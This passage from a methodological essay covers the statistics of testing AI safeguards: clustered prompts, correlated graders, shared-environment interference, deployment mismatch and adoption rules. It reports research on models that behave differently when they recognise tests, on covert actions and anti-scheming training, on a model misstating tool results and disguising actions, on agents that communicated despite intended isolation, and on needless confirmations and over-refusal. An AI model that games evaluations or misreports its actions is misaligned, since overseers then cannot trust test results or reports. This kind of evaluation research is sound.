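Repeated samples add even less when the model hardly varies its answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small open models each of 876 harmful prompts five times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next word. The label (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed between samples on only 5% to 12% of prompts, and some of those changes came from the grader. At temperature 1, which allows more randomness, the label changed on 13% to 24% of prompts.

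Larsen argues that single-sample tests are unreliable, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the label from repeated sampling only 90% of the time. That is a good reason to repeat samples if the aim is to classify each prompt. If the aim is to estimate an average harm rate, mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel, and new prompts are usually a better use of the budget.

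Repeated sampling also helps more on some tasks than others. NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about logical validity, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated samples would help more there.

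Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 described a test with 328 harmful prompts, each sampled five times. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.8, the 1,640 responses gave about as much information as 390 independent ones.

### Measured cases

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. The audit collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts under three conditions: no safeguard, a short instruction to challenge false premises, and a longer reasoning procedure. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15. The responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published standard errors were about 2.3 times too small, as Keough acknowledges.

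The main result holds after the correction. The short instruction lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 on a five-point scale, a difference of about 19 standard errors even after inflating them. A design effect of 5.15 is probably too high for this comparison, because every condition used the same prompts and much of the variation in their difficulty cancels out. However, Keough started with ten sample prompts in each of seven categories and had Claude write most of the rest. Prompts based on the same samples may be correlated, and a correction for repeated prompts doesn't account for that.

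In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues looked for this kind of similarity in four sets of attack prompts. They grouped prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their measure counts each group as a single sample, so it gives the largest possible correction for those groups.

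### Correlated graders

A grader that misjudges one version of a template will often misjudge the other four, which adds to the correlation between trials. Having the grader rate the same answer again helps little. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models judge whether answers matched a reference. On the easier of two tests, the correlation between ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

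More ratings wouldn't have helped much. As the number of ratings, m, grows, the effective number, m/[1 + (m − 1)r], approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand ratings are worth less than two independent ones. Across the settings Zhang and Martinez studied, the limit 1/r ranged from 1.04 to 3.13.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. Zhang and Martinez tried a standard method for estimating a grader's error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels. The method assumes that ratings are independent, so a grader that keeps repeating a mistake looks consistently right. The method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value from human labels. Allowing for correlation raised coverage to 90%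 on the easier test, but made the intervals about twelve times wider.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another set of sentences, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best model.

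The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which people disagreed, and models may share fewer errors on clear cases. But Kohli again found about two effective votes when the models chose the better of two responses, a task closer to safety grading. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. For a small pilot, a second human reader is likely to add more than a sixth model would.

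### Trials that change other trials

The definition of the average effect assumes that the outcome of a case doesn't depend on what happens in other cases. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption "interference".

Suppose agents in both arms can read and write the same notes file. An agent without the safeguard finds a way around a restriction and writes it down, and an agent with the safeguard later reads the note and uses the workaround. The safeguard then looks less effective than it would have if the arms had not shared notes. Or an agent with the safeguard leaves a warning that makes agents without it more careful, which also shrinks the measured difference.

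Shared tools can bias the result in either direction. If the test's email server fails halfway through, later agents can't send customer records to anyone, and the grader marks their responses harmless. A team that ran the control arm first would wrongly attribute the drop in harmful responses to the safeguard.

Neither a design effect nor more trials in the same environment can correct this bias. The usual solution is to give every trial fresh files, memory and accounts, and to run the two arms in random order. If agents will share memory in real use, the team should instead set up several separate environments and randomly assign each one to an arm. The effective sample size may then be closer to the number of environments than to the number of agents. The team also has to check that its isolation works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*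 (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

Human testers also carry information between trials. A red teamer who attacks the unprotected model first will be more skilled when they attack the safeguarded one, which hides some of the safeguard's benefit. Randomizing the order fixes this, but testers can still follow up on their successes. Suppose a tester tries ten ideas, two of which produce harm, and then writes four variants of each successful idea. If half the variants produce harm, the tester records 6 harmful responses in 18 trials, or 33%, although only 20% of the original ideas worked. Counting only the first version of each idea removes the distortion.

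### Analysing the pilot by template

The simplest remedy for clustering is to treat each template as one observation. Suppose the eight harmful responses without the safeguard came from four templates, which produced 4, 2, 1 and 1, and both harmful responses with the safeguard came from a single template. The team calculates a harm rate for each of the 16 templates and compares the eight rates without the safeguard to the eight with it.

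| Analysis | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| z-test on 80 independent trials | 0.043 |
| Clustered standard errors | 0.15 |
| t-test on the templates' harm rates | 0.20 |
| Random reassignment of templates | 0.30 |

The last test considers every way the team could have randomly assigned eight templates to each arm. Of the 12,870 possible assignments, 30% would have split the ten harmful responses at least as unevenly as eight to two. The test is valid whatever the correlation within templates, because it relies only on the random assignment. Its p-value is high because all ten harmful responses came from five templates, and random assignment could easily have put most of those templates in one arm.

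Clustered standard errors keep the individual trials and adjust the variance. To the usual variance of an arm's average, they add

(1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

where yᵢ is the outcome of trial i, ȳ is the arm's average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different trials in the same cluster. If trials in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. The team doesn't have to know r or have clusters of equal size.

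This method needs many clusters. Eight templates give a poor estimate of how much templates vary, usually one that is too low. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with clustered questions and found that, in small samples, both ordinary intervals and those from clustered standard errors contained the true rate less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

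### Hierarchical models

That Bayesian model gives every template its own harm rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. If θ is the overall harm rate and θₜ is the rate for template t, then

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The larger d is, the less the rates vary between templates. The correlation between two trials of the same template is 1/(1 + d), so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 2.3. The model estimates θ and d together.

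With few templates, the answer depends partly on the prior for d. Bowyer and colleagues used a prior that gives a 63% probability to correlations above 0.5, which is cautious for versions of a template but reasonable for repeated samples of a prompt. Their simulations also drew data from the model that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favoured that analysis. When they varied the distributions behind the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

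A team can use this model only if it knows which trials belong together. Llewellyn and colleagues designed a model for benchmarks that lack this information. It treats the number of clusters as unknown, groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. Its errors in predicting held-out results were 4% to 73% lower than those of simpler methods.

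The method's intervals can still be too narrow. For one attack on the small model Mamba-2.8B, it estimated a rate of 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. With human-labelled clusters, the estimate was 20%, which is outside that interval. The ordinary interval was much wider, from 22% to 40%. The method averages over the clusters in the benchmark, so its interval leaves out uncertainty about how the language model would respond to other kinds of attack. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to similar behaviour, since a small change to a prompt can turn a refusal into compliance.

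### More templates or more versions

Analysis can't recover information that the trials don't contain, so the choice of templates matters more than the choice of analysis method. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

| Templates per arm | Versions of each | Trials per arm | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 31 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 11 |
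| 8 | 20 | 160 | 24 |

Quadrupling the number of trials by writing more versions of the same eight templates raises the effective sample size only from 18 to 24. It cannot exceed 8/0.3, or about 27, however many versions the team runs.

New templates cost more than new versions, though, because someone has to think of a different situation. If a new template costs C times as much as running one more version, the most efficient number of versions is

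√(C × (1 − r)/r)

When r is 0.3, five versions per template is the best choice if a template costs about 11 times as much as a run. If runs are expensive agent tasks and templates are quick to write, the team should write more templates and run each once or twice.

The team could also have used its 16 templates better by testing each one in both arms, so that most of the effect of a template's difficulty would cancel when the arms were compared. The remaining uncertainty would come from randomness in the responses and from differences in how well the safeguard works on each template. Keeping each template in a single arm makes sense if trials of the same template could affect each other, but there is little reason to do so when the model starts every conversation afresh.

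### Evidence that multiplies

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test that finds no harm. For 40 independent trials without a harmful response, the upper limit on the harm rate was about 7%. If the trials come from eight templates with a within-template correlation of 0.3, and the templates' harm rates follow a Beta distribution, the limit rises to about 12%.

Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one policy for every trial, so its responses all share a single cause. If an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, passing any number of trials can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

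An e-process, the running measure of evidence that allows unlimited looks, also multiplies one factor per trial, but it doesn't require independent trials. Take Wald's ratio with a known baseline of 20%, where each harmless response multiplies the wealth by 1.1875 and each harmful one by 0.25. Let q be the probability that the next response is harmful, given everything that has happened so far. The average multiplier is

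0.25q + 1.1875(1 − q) = 1.1875 − 0.9375q

This is at most 1 whenever q is at least 20%. The limit on false positives therefore holds if q never falls below 20% when the safeguard is useless. Earlier trials can influence later ones in any way that keeps q at or above 20% in that case.

The bound no longer holds when trials are versions of the same template. With a correlation of 0.3, one harmless response lowers the chance that the next version will produce harm from 20% to 14%, and four lower it to about 7%. The average multiplier is then above 1, so the wealth tends to grow even though the safeguard does nothing. Under the same Beta assumption, a useless safeguard has about a 14% chance of reaching a wealth of 20 within 40 trials, above the intended limit of 5%. The chance would be 3.5% if the trials were independent.

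The team can repair this by making one bet per template. After all five versions have run, it multiplies the wealth by

1 + 1.25 × (0.2 − share of harmful responses)

The bet is fair if a useless safeguard leaves the expected share at 20% or more, given the results from earlier templates. But even eight templates with no harmful responses would bring the wealth only to about 6, so a pilot of this size could never reach 20.

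Even the bound for whole templates can fail. A tester who runs out of ideas may write easier scenarios towards the end, or later agents may find notes that warn them about the test. Either would lower the expected share of harmful responses below 20% even if the safeguard had no effect, and the drop would add to the e-process's evidence that the safeguard works.

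## From the pilot to real use

A pilot with independent trials, a reliable grader and a valid stopping rule gives a trustworthy estimate of the safeguard's average effect in the kinds of cases the pilot sampled. After launch, the safeguard is used on a different population of cases. More pilot trials narrow the interval around the estimate, but they don't bring the estimate closer to the effect in real use.

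### The deployment effect as a weighted average

Suppose requests fall into types, and write τₜ for the safeguard's average effect on type t. If type t makes up a share pₜ of the pilot and a share wₜ of real use, then

pilot effect = Σ pₜτₜ

deployment effect = Σ wₜτₜ

The gap between them is Σ (pₜ − wₜ)τₜ. It is zero if the two mixes match or if the effect is the same for every type.

Suppose the assistant in the pilot with 80 scenarios works for an online pharmacy, and the safeguard is a system prompt that tells it to withhold customer records when in doubt. In six of the eight templates in each arm, a stranger tries to get a customer's records. In the other two, someone needs the information, such as a hospital doctor asking what medication an unconscious customer takes, and the harmful response is to withhold it. Suppose the true rates are as follows.

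| Type of request | Harm rate without the safeguard | Harm rate with it | Effect | Share of pilot | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger seeking records | 26% | 5% | 21 points | 75% | 2% |
| Genuine need | 2% | 5% | −3 points | 25% | 98% |

In the pilot mix, the safeguard reduces the harm rate by 0.75 × 21 − 0.25 × 3, or 15 points, which is what the team observed. In real use, the reduction is 0.02 × 21 − 0.98 × 3, or about −2.5 points, so the safeguard doubles the harm rate from 2.5% to 5%. It reduces harm only if strangers make more than one in eight of the requests.

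The pilot would probably not reveal this. It has ten trials per arm with a genuine need, and the most likely result in either arm is no harmful responses. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, the team would need nearly 600 such trials per arm. If the team knows the real shares, it can reweight the results to remove the bias. But the reweighted estimate depends almost entirely on those ten trials per arm, and its standard error is about 8 points.

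### Users and models that change after launch

The safeguard itself can also change the weights, because people may respond to it in ways that a pilot with fixed scenarios doesn't measure. In the pharmacy example, a stranger who fails once may try again with different wording. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success, close to the 26% for a single attempt without the safeguard. Doctors may also learn to give their credentials first, which would reduce the harm from wrongly withheld records.

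Updates change how often a model misbehaves, and therefore how much harm a safeguard can prevent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations across four releases. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. A safeguard that prevented 15 harmful responses in every 100 on one model can prevent at most three on a successor that produces only three without it.

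For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was updating system prompts during those weeks.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a pilot, they may suspect a test in most cases, which rarely happens in real use. If the model suspects a test equally often with and without the safeguard, the pilot usually understates the safeguard's effect, because the suspicion has already prevented some of the harm. If the safeguard makes the model more suspicious, the pilot can show an effect that does not exist in real use.

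Suppose a model responds harmfully in 25% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. It suspects a test in 20% of trials without the safeguard and in 80% with it. The measured harm rate falls from 20% to 5%, as in the pilot. In real use, where the model has little reason to suspect a test, the safeguard would prevent almost no harm.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information (Schoen et al., *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested for alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert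 actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the fall.

Those tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same suite and on a group of tests for cheating at tasks. It reasoned about how it was being overseen in more than 60% of runs in each group, but in 0.12% of real conversations.

The same ambiguity affects ordinary model releases. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also that it was significantly more likely than earlier models to say it was being tested. The improvement could mean that the model behaves better, that it is better at spotting tests, or both.

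### How much awareness changes the results

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This comparison doesn't show that suspecting a test caused the safer behaviour, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may prompt both suspicion and caution.

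In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared repeated answers to the same question and found that answers that mentioned a test were modestly more likely to be refusals. They also tested an open model at ten points during its reinforcement learning, and by the end it mentioned tests about 1.5 times as often as at the start. An intervention that consists of further training could therefore unintentionally make a model more aware of being tested.

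However, models' spoken awareness of being tested can explain only a small part of a benchmark score. Bharadwaj and Kirk built on a study by the company Goodfire and AISI, in which 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test, and those responses were 3 to 18 percentage points more likely to be refusals. Even at the top of both ranges, this effect adds only about one percentage point to the overall refusal rate.

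Models may recognize a test without saying so, so pilot transcripts that never mention a test don't rule out test awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activations of six open models. In every model, a simple linear measure ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real chat more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would. Some of the separation may come from differences in topic and style between test prompts and real chats.

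Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer, either. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and slightly more, to 12.2%, when it said the situation was real. In one model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, warn that a model may comply more readily when its actions seem to have no real consequences. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models also behave badly in tests because they act out what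 they think safety researchers expect.

Researchers can test whether awareness affects a model's behavior by suppressing the model's internal representation of it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported modest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other evaluations (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preservation in the two models where the researchers tried this.

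A team running a safety pilot needs to know whether the model's awareness of being tested changes the safeguard's measured effect. The team could write a more and a less realistic version of every scenario, assign them at random within each arm, and compare the safeguard's effect in the two versions. Discarding the trials in which the model mentions a test would be a mistake, because the safeguard may make the model voice suspicion in the most dangerous scenarios, and the safeguard arm would then be left with easier cases than the control arm.

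### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses both the mix of requests and test awareness by taking its test cases from real use. Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from conversations with the current model, delete everything after each sampled message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders measure the rates of known kinds, which serve as forecasts. After release, the same graders measure the rates in real use.

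The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to false claims to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

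In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replayed conversations were hard to tell from real ones. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among categories that both methods covered, 13 changes between releases were at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the existing test predicted 7 (54%). Across all categories, including those the existing test doesn't cover, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

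Thirteen comparisons is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed on five of them. The simulation was right on all five, which gives a p-value of 0.06 in an exact McNemar test, even assuming the comparisons are independent. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where the existing test had found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 comparisons and the existing test on 16.

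The simulation did worse against a much simpler baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so the 8 of 11 figure overstates how useful the method would have been at the time.

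The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They checked this by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations, which guaranteed the right mix of requests. If the environment had been reproduced perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The audit did better than the forecast on calculator hacking. When applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour, the audit would have found the problem before release.

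The researchers registered one set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and a revised set afterwards, before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baselines, which weakened the simulation's results against both rivals.

Outsiders can use the method with public data, but the forecasts are somewhat less accurate. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

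Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files and services. In a test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

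### What a simulation leaves open about an intervention

Deployment simulation predicts the combined effect of everything that changed between two models. GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2 in many ways, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether a particular safeguard had helped. To find out, a team could have the same model respond to each conversation with and without the safeguard. This paired experiment would measure the safeguard's causal effect on a realistic mix of requests.

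That effect would cover only the next reply. The earlier part of each conversation took place without the safeguard, and the user never gets to respond to the new answer. If a safeguard leads users to rephrase a refused request until they succeed, it would look better in the simulation than in real use. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those experiments compared whole models. The effect of a safeguard that refuses more often may depend more on what users do next.

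Realistic conversations also contain very little harm. Suppose a safeguard halves a harm that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies. With separate arms, a team would need about 470,000 replies per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A pilot with 40 ordinary conversations per arm would almost certainly contain no harm in either arm. OpenAI says the method cannot detect harms rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red teaming for those.

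### Why a small pilot may do best with one group

A small pilot therefore has to concentrate on cases where the safeguard has something to prevent. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, give a more general argument for concentrating a small sample. In their model, a pilot that reaches statistical significance leads to a larger follow-up trial, and a significant result there leads to adoption. They choose the pilot's mix of types to maximise

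average of (pilot passes × follow-up passes × effect in the target population)

where each "passes" is 1 or 0, and the average is over the designer's prior for the effects.

Let sₜ be the number of trials of type t and n the total. If outcomes are scaled so that their noise has variance 1, the pilot's test statistic has mean

Σ sₜτₜ / √n

This is the signal-to-noise ratio. In a small pilot it is close to zero, and the chance of passing rises roughly in proportion to it. Write Y for the eventual payoff, which is the effect in the target population if the follow-up passes and zero otherwise. The part of the expected payoff that depends on the design is then approximately proportional to

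Σ sₜ E[Yτₜ] / √n

where E[Yτₜ] is the prior average of Y times τₜ. If all types cost the same, this equals √n times a weighted average of the E[Yτₜ] values. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the best design spends every trial on the type with the largest value. If costs differ, the designer divides each value by the square root of the type's cost and picks the largest result. The advantage doesn't come from similar subjects giving less noisy results, because the model assigns every type the same noise. It comes from not diluting the strongest signal.

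The type with the largest expected benefit is not always the best choice, because E[Yτₜ] is also higher when the effect on that type is a good guide to the effect in the target population. If the designer expects the same effect everywhere, the best choice is the type that is easiest to recruit.

The conclusion reverses for large pilots. Once chance error is negligible, only a representative sample avoids wrong decisions. A pilot on any other mix will still approve some interventions that help its sample but harm the target population, and reject some that harm its sample but help the target population.

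Li and colleagues illustrate the switch with a programme that teaches pupils that ability can grow. They divide schools into six types by achievement and by how supportive pupils are of one another, and base the prior on past education trials. Sampling only the most promising type is best for pilots with fewer than 323 pupils. A representative sample becomes better than sampling only that type at 823 pupils, and is close to the best possible design above about 2,000.

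These thresholds don't apply directly to AI pilots, but a rough comparison is possible. At 323 pupils, the standard error is about half the prior standard deviation of the effects. In the pilot with 40 trials per arm, the standard error is 7.2 points, while a plausible standard deviation for the effects of such safeguards is 4 or 5 points. That pilot is much noisier relative to the effects it measures, so it probably falls well within the range where one group does best.

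### When the argument for one group applies

The pharmacy example shows how much depends on the follow-up trial. With 40 trials per arm, a pilot using only strangers would have an expected z-statistic of about 2.7, compared with 2.1 for the original mix and −0.6 for the real mix. The strangers-only pilot is therefore the most likely to pass, even though it would not detect the harm at all. A large, representative follow-up would probably reveal the mistake, but a team that goes straight from the pilot to adoption would not run one. Li and colleagues' model includes no cost for running the follow-up.

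Even without the follow-up in the model, a small enough budget is still best spent on one group rather than a representative sample. But how well that group predicts results in the target population then matters more. In the pharmacy example, that would favour genuine requests, which make up 98% of real use.

The result also assumes that the team uses the pilot only for a significance test. A mixed sample may be better for a team that reweights its results, compares effects between types or decides from a posterior. The designer also needs a sensible prior for each type, because a team that is wrong about where its safeguard works best will concentrate its whole pilot in the wrong place.

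### Why effects shrink at scale

Researchers who study programmes for diet, exercise and other behaviour have long seen promising pilots lead to disappointing trials. In *Small studies, big decisions*, Beets, von Klinggraeff and colleagues (2021) call this decline a "voltage drop" and trace part of it to features of the pilots. The pilots in their earlier review, which had all led to larger trials, had a median of 61 participants. Effects fell considerably when a programme's designers or their students delivered it in the pilot and ordinary practitioners delivered it in the larger trial. Intensive support for staff, unusually willing participants and short programmes also made pilots look better than the larger trials.

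A system prompt needs no skilled practitioner, since the software delivers the same text every time. But its developers may have tuned the wording to one model and one set of tools, and fixed problems as they arose during the pilot. In real use, other teams add their own instructions around it. A safeguard that works in the first reply may also fail after fifty, and a pilot that tests only single replies would miss this.

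Li and colleagues agree with Beets and colleagues that a narrow, favourable sample makes an effect easier to detect, but their advice differs because they have different uses of the pilot in mind. Li and colleagues use such a sample to decide whether a larger trial is worth running, and leave it to that trial to estimate the effect. Beets and colleagues want pilots to match the people and settings of the larger trial because they are concerned about researchers who carry forward the pilot's estimate and their impressions from it of how practical the programme is.

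They advise running another pilot if the first relied on expert delivery, support or participants that the larger trial won't have. For a safeguard, that means keeping its wording fixed, handing it to a team that didn't write it, and testing it in long conversations with the tools and instructions that real users will encounter.

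## Deciding whether to roll out, wait or stop

Even with a precise estimate of a safeguard's effect in real use, a team needs a rule for deciding whether to adopt it. The team can adopt the safeguard if the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05, if the posterior probability of a benefit is above a threshold such as 0.975, or if adoption has a higher expected value than the alternatives.

### Three rules applied to one pilot

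The pilot with 80 scenarios passes a significance rule with the z-test but not with Fisher's exact test. It passes a posterior rule with a 0.975 threshold if any reduction counts, but not if the reduction has to exceed 5 points. Neither rule accounts for how common risky requests are, how bad the harm is, or how many harmless requests the safeguard would refuse.

An expected-value rule needs all of those figures:

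expected benefit per day = R × (fall in harm rate) × h − N × (rise in over-refusal) × c

Here R and N are the daily numbers of risky and harmless requests, h is how bad a harmful response is, and c is how bad it is to refuse a harmless request. Suppose the assistant gets 100 risky requests and 10,000 harmless ones a day. Using its record of earlier safeguards as a prior, the team estimated that the safeguard reduces the rate of harmful responses by about 6 percentage points. If over-refusal rises by one percentage point, the safeguard prevents about 6 harmful responses a day and adds 100 needless refusals. It is worth adopting if one harmful response is worse than about 17 needless refusals, which is almost certainly true of a leak of customer records but probably not of a rude reply.

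This formula uses only averages, so the width of the interval wouldn't matter if the team had to make a final decision today. Uncertainty matters when the team can test further or reverse its decision, or when the costs aren't proportional to the size of the effect.

A posterior threshold can give the same answer more quickly. If a safeguard gains G a day when it works and loses L a day when it doesn't, adopting it has positive expected value when the probability that it works exceeds L/(G + L). A threshold of 0.975 is therefore right when the loss is 39 times the gain.

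Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use an expected-value rule on a pilot of 50 tasks. Their intervention is a second model that watches an AI agent and steps in when it predicts failure. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

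p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d). In simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. The threshold was 82%, so the rule favoured adoption.

A rule requiring statistical significance would probably have rejected the intervention after the pilot. The published rates are consistent with 16 rescued runs and 9 ruined ones over three repetitions of the pilot (p = 0.23, McNemar's test). On the full set of 202 tasks, all four versions of the intervention helped this agent, and the best raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.014). Another agent answered 64% of a set of questions correctly without the intervention, and the intervention lowered its success rate by about 26 points. The model used to predict failure was good at it, but this other agent had many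 more successes that the intervention could ruin.

### When the team uses the estimate twice

A team may use the same pilot estimate to decide whether to adopt a safeguard and, after adopting it, how far to relax its other precautions. An overestimate can then lead the team both to adopt a safeguard it should have rejected and to relax the other precautions too far. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (He, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for firms, such as a retailer that tests self-checkout in a few stores, then decides whether to install it everywhere and how much stock each store should hold.

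One recommendation is to replace the posterior mean with a different percentile, chosen before the data arrive to minimise the expected loss. The two decisions can need different percentiles. In the safeguard example, the posterior has a mean of about 6 points and a standard deviation of 3.5. A team that fears overestimation might plan its other precautions around the 25th percentile, which is about 3.5 points. A firm with more to gain from a large effect than to lose from a small one should adjust upwards instead. The adjustment shrinks as the sample grows, so it matters most after a small experiment.

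### Waiting for another test

Suppose that after a pilot the team thinks the safeguard has a 0.8 probability of producing a net benefit of 10 units a day and a 0.2 probability of producing a net loss of 20 units a day. A unit might be one prevented harm, with over-refusal already subtracted. Rolling the safeguard out immediately has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 units a day.

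The team could instead spend ten days on another test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the safeguard works.

| Test result | Probability of result | Chance that the safeguard works | Value of rollout per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 74% | 97% | 9.2 |
| Fail | 26% | 31% | −10.8 |

The team would roll out only after a pass, which is worth 0.74 × 9.2, or 6.8 units a day on average. But it would earn nothing during the test. If the safeguard would be in use for H days in total, waiting is better when

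6.8 × (H − 10) > 4 × H

which means H must be more than about 24 days. Put another way, the test adds 2.8 units to each later day and costs 40 units in delay. If the test also costs money worth 28 units, the team needs another ten days of use to recover it.

A decision about an AI system may apply for only a short time. If the developer plans to replace the model in three weeks and the result won't apply to the next one, the team should roll out the safeguard now, even with a one-in-five chance that it does harm.

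Delay can also hold up other work. In *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning*, Amazon researchers Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) note that one experiment can keep other teams from using the same part of a website. Each week, their method compares launching a feature, dropping it and continuing to test, and selects the option with the highest expected value. They found that rules based on error rates were too conservative for this purpose. But most of Amazon's experiments carry little risk, so the finding doesn't justify quick decisions about rare, severe harms.

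### The value of sample information

The general calculation compares the best decision after the test with the best decision now:

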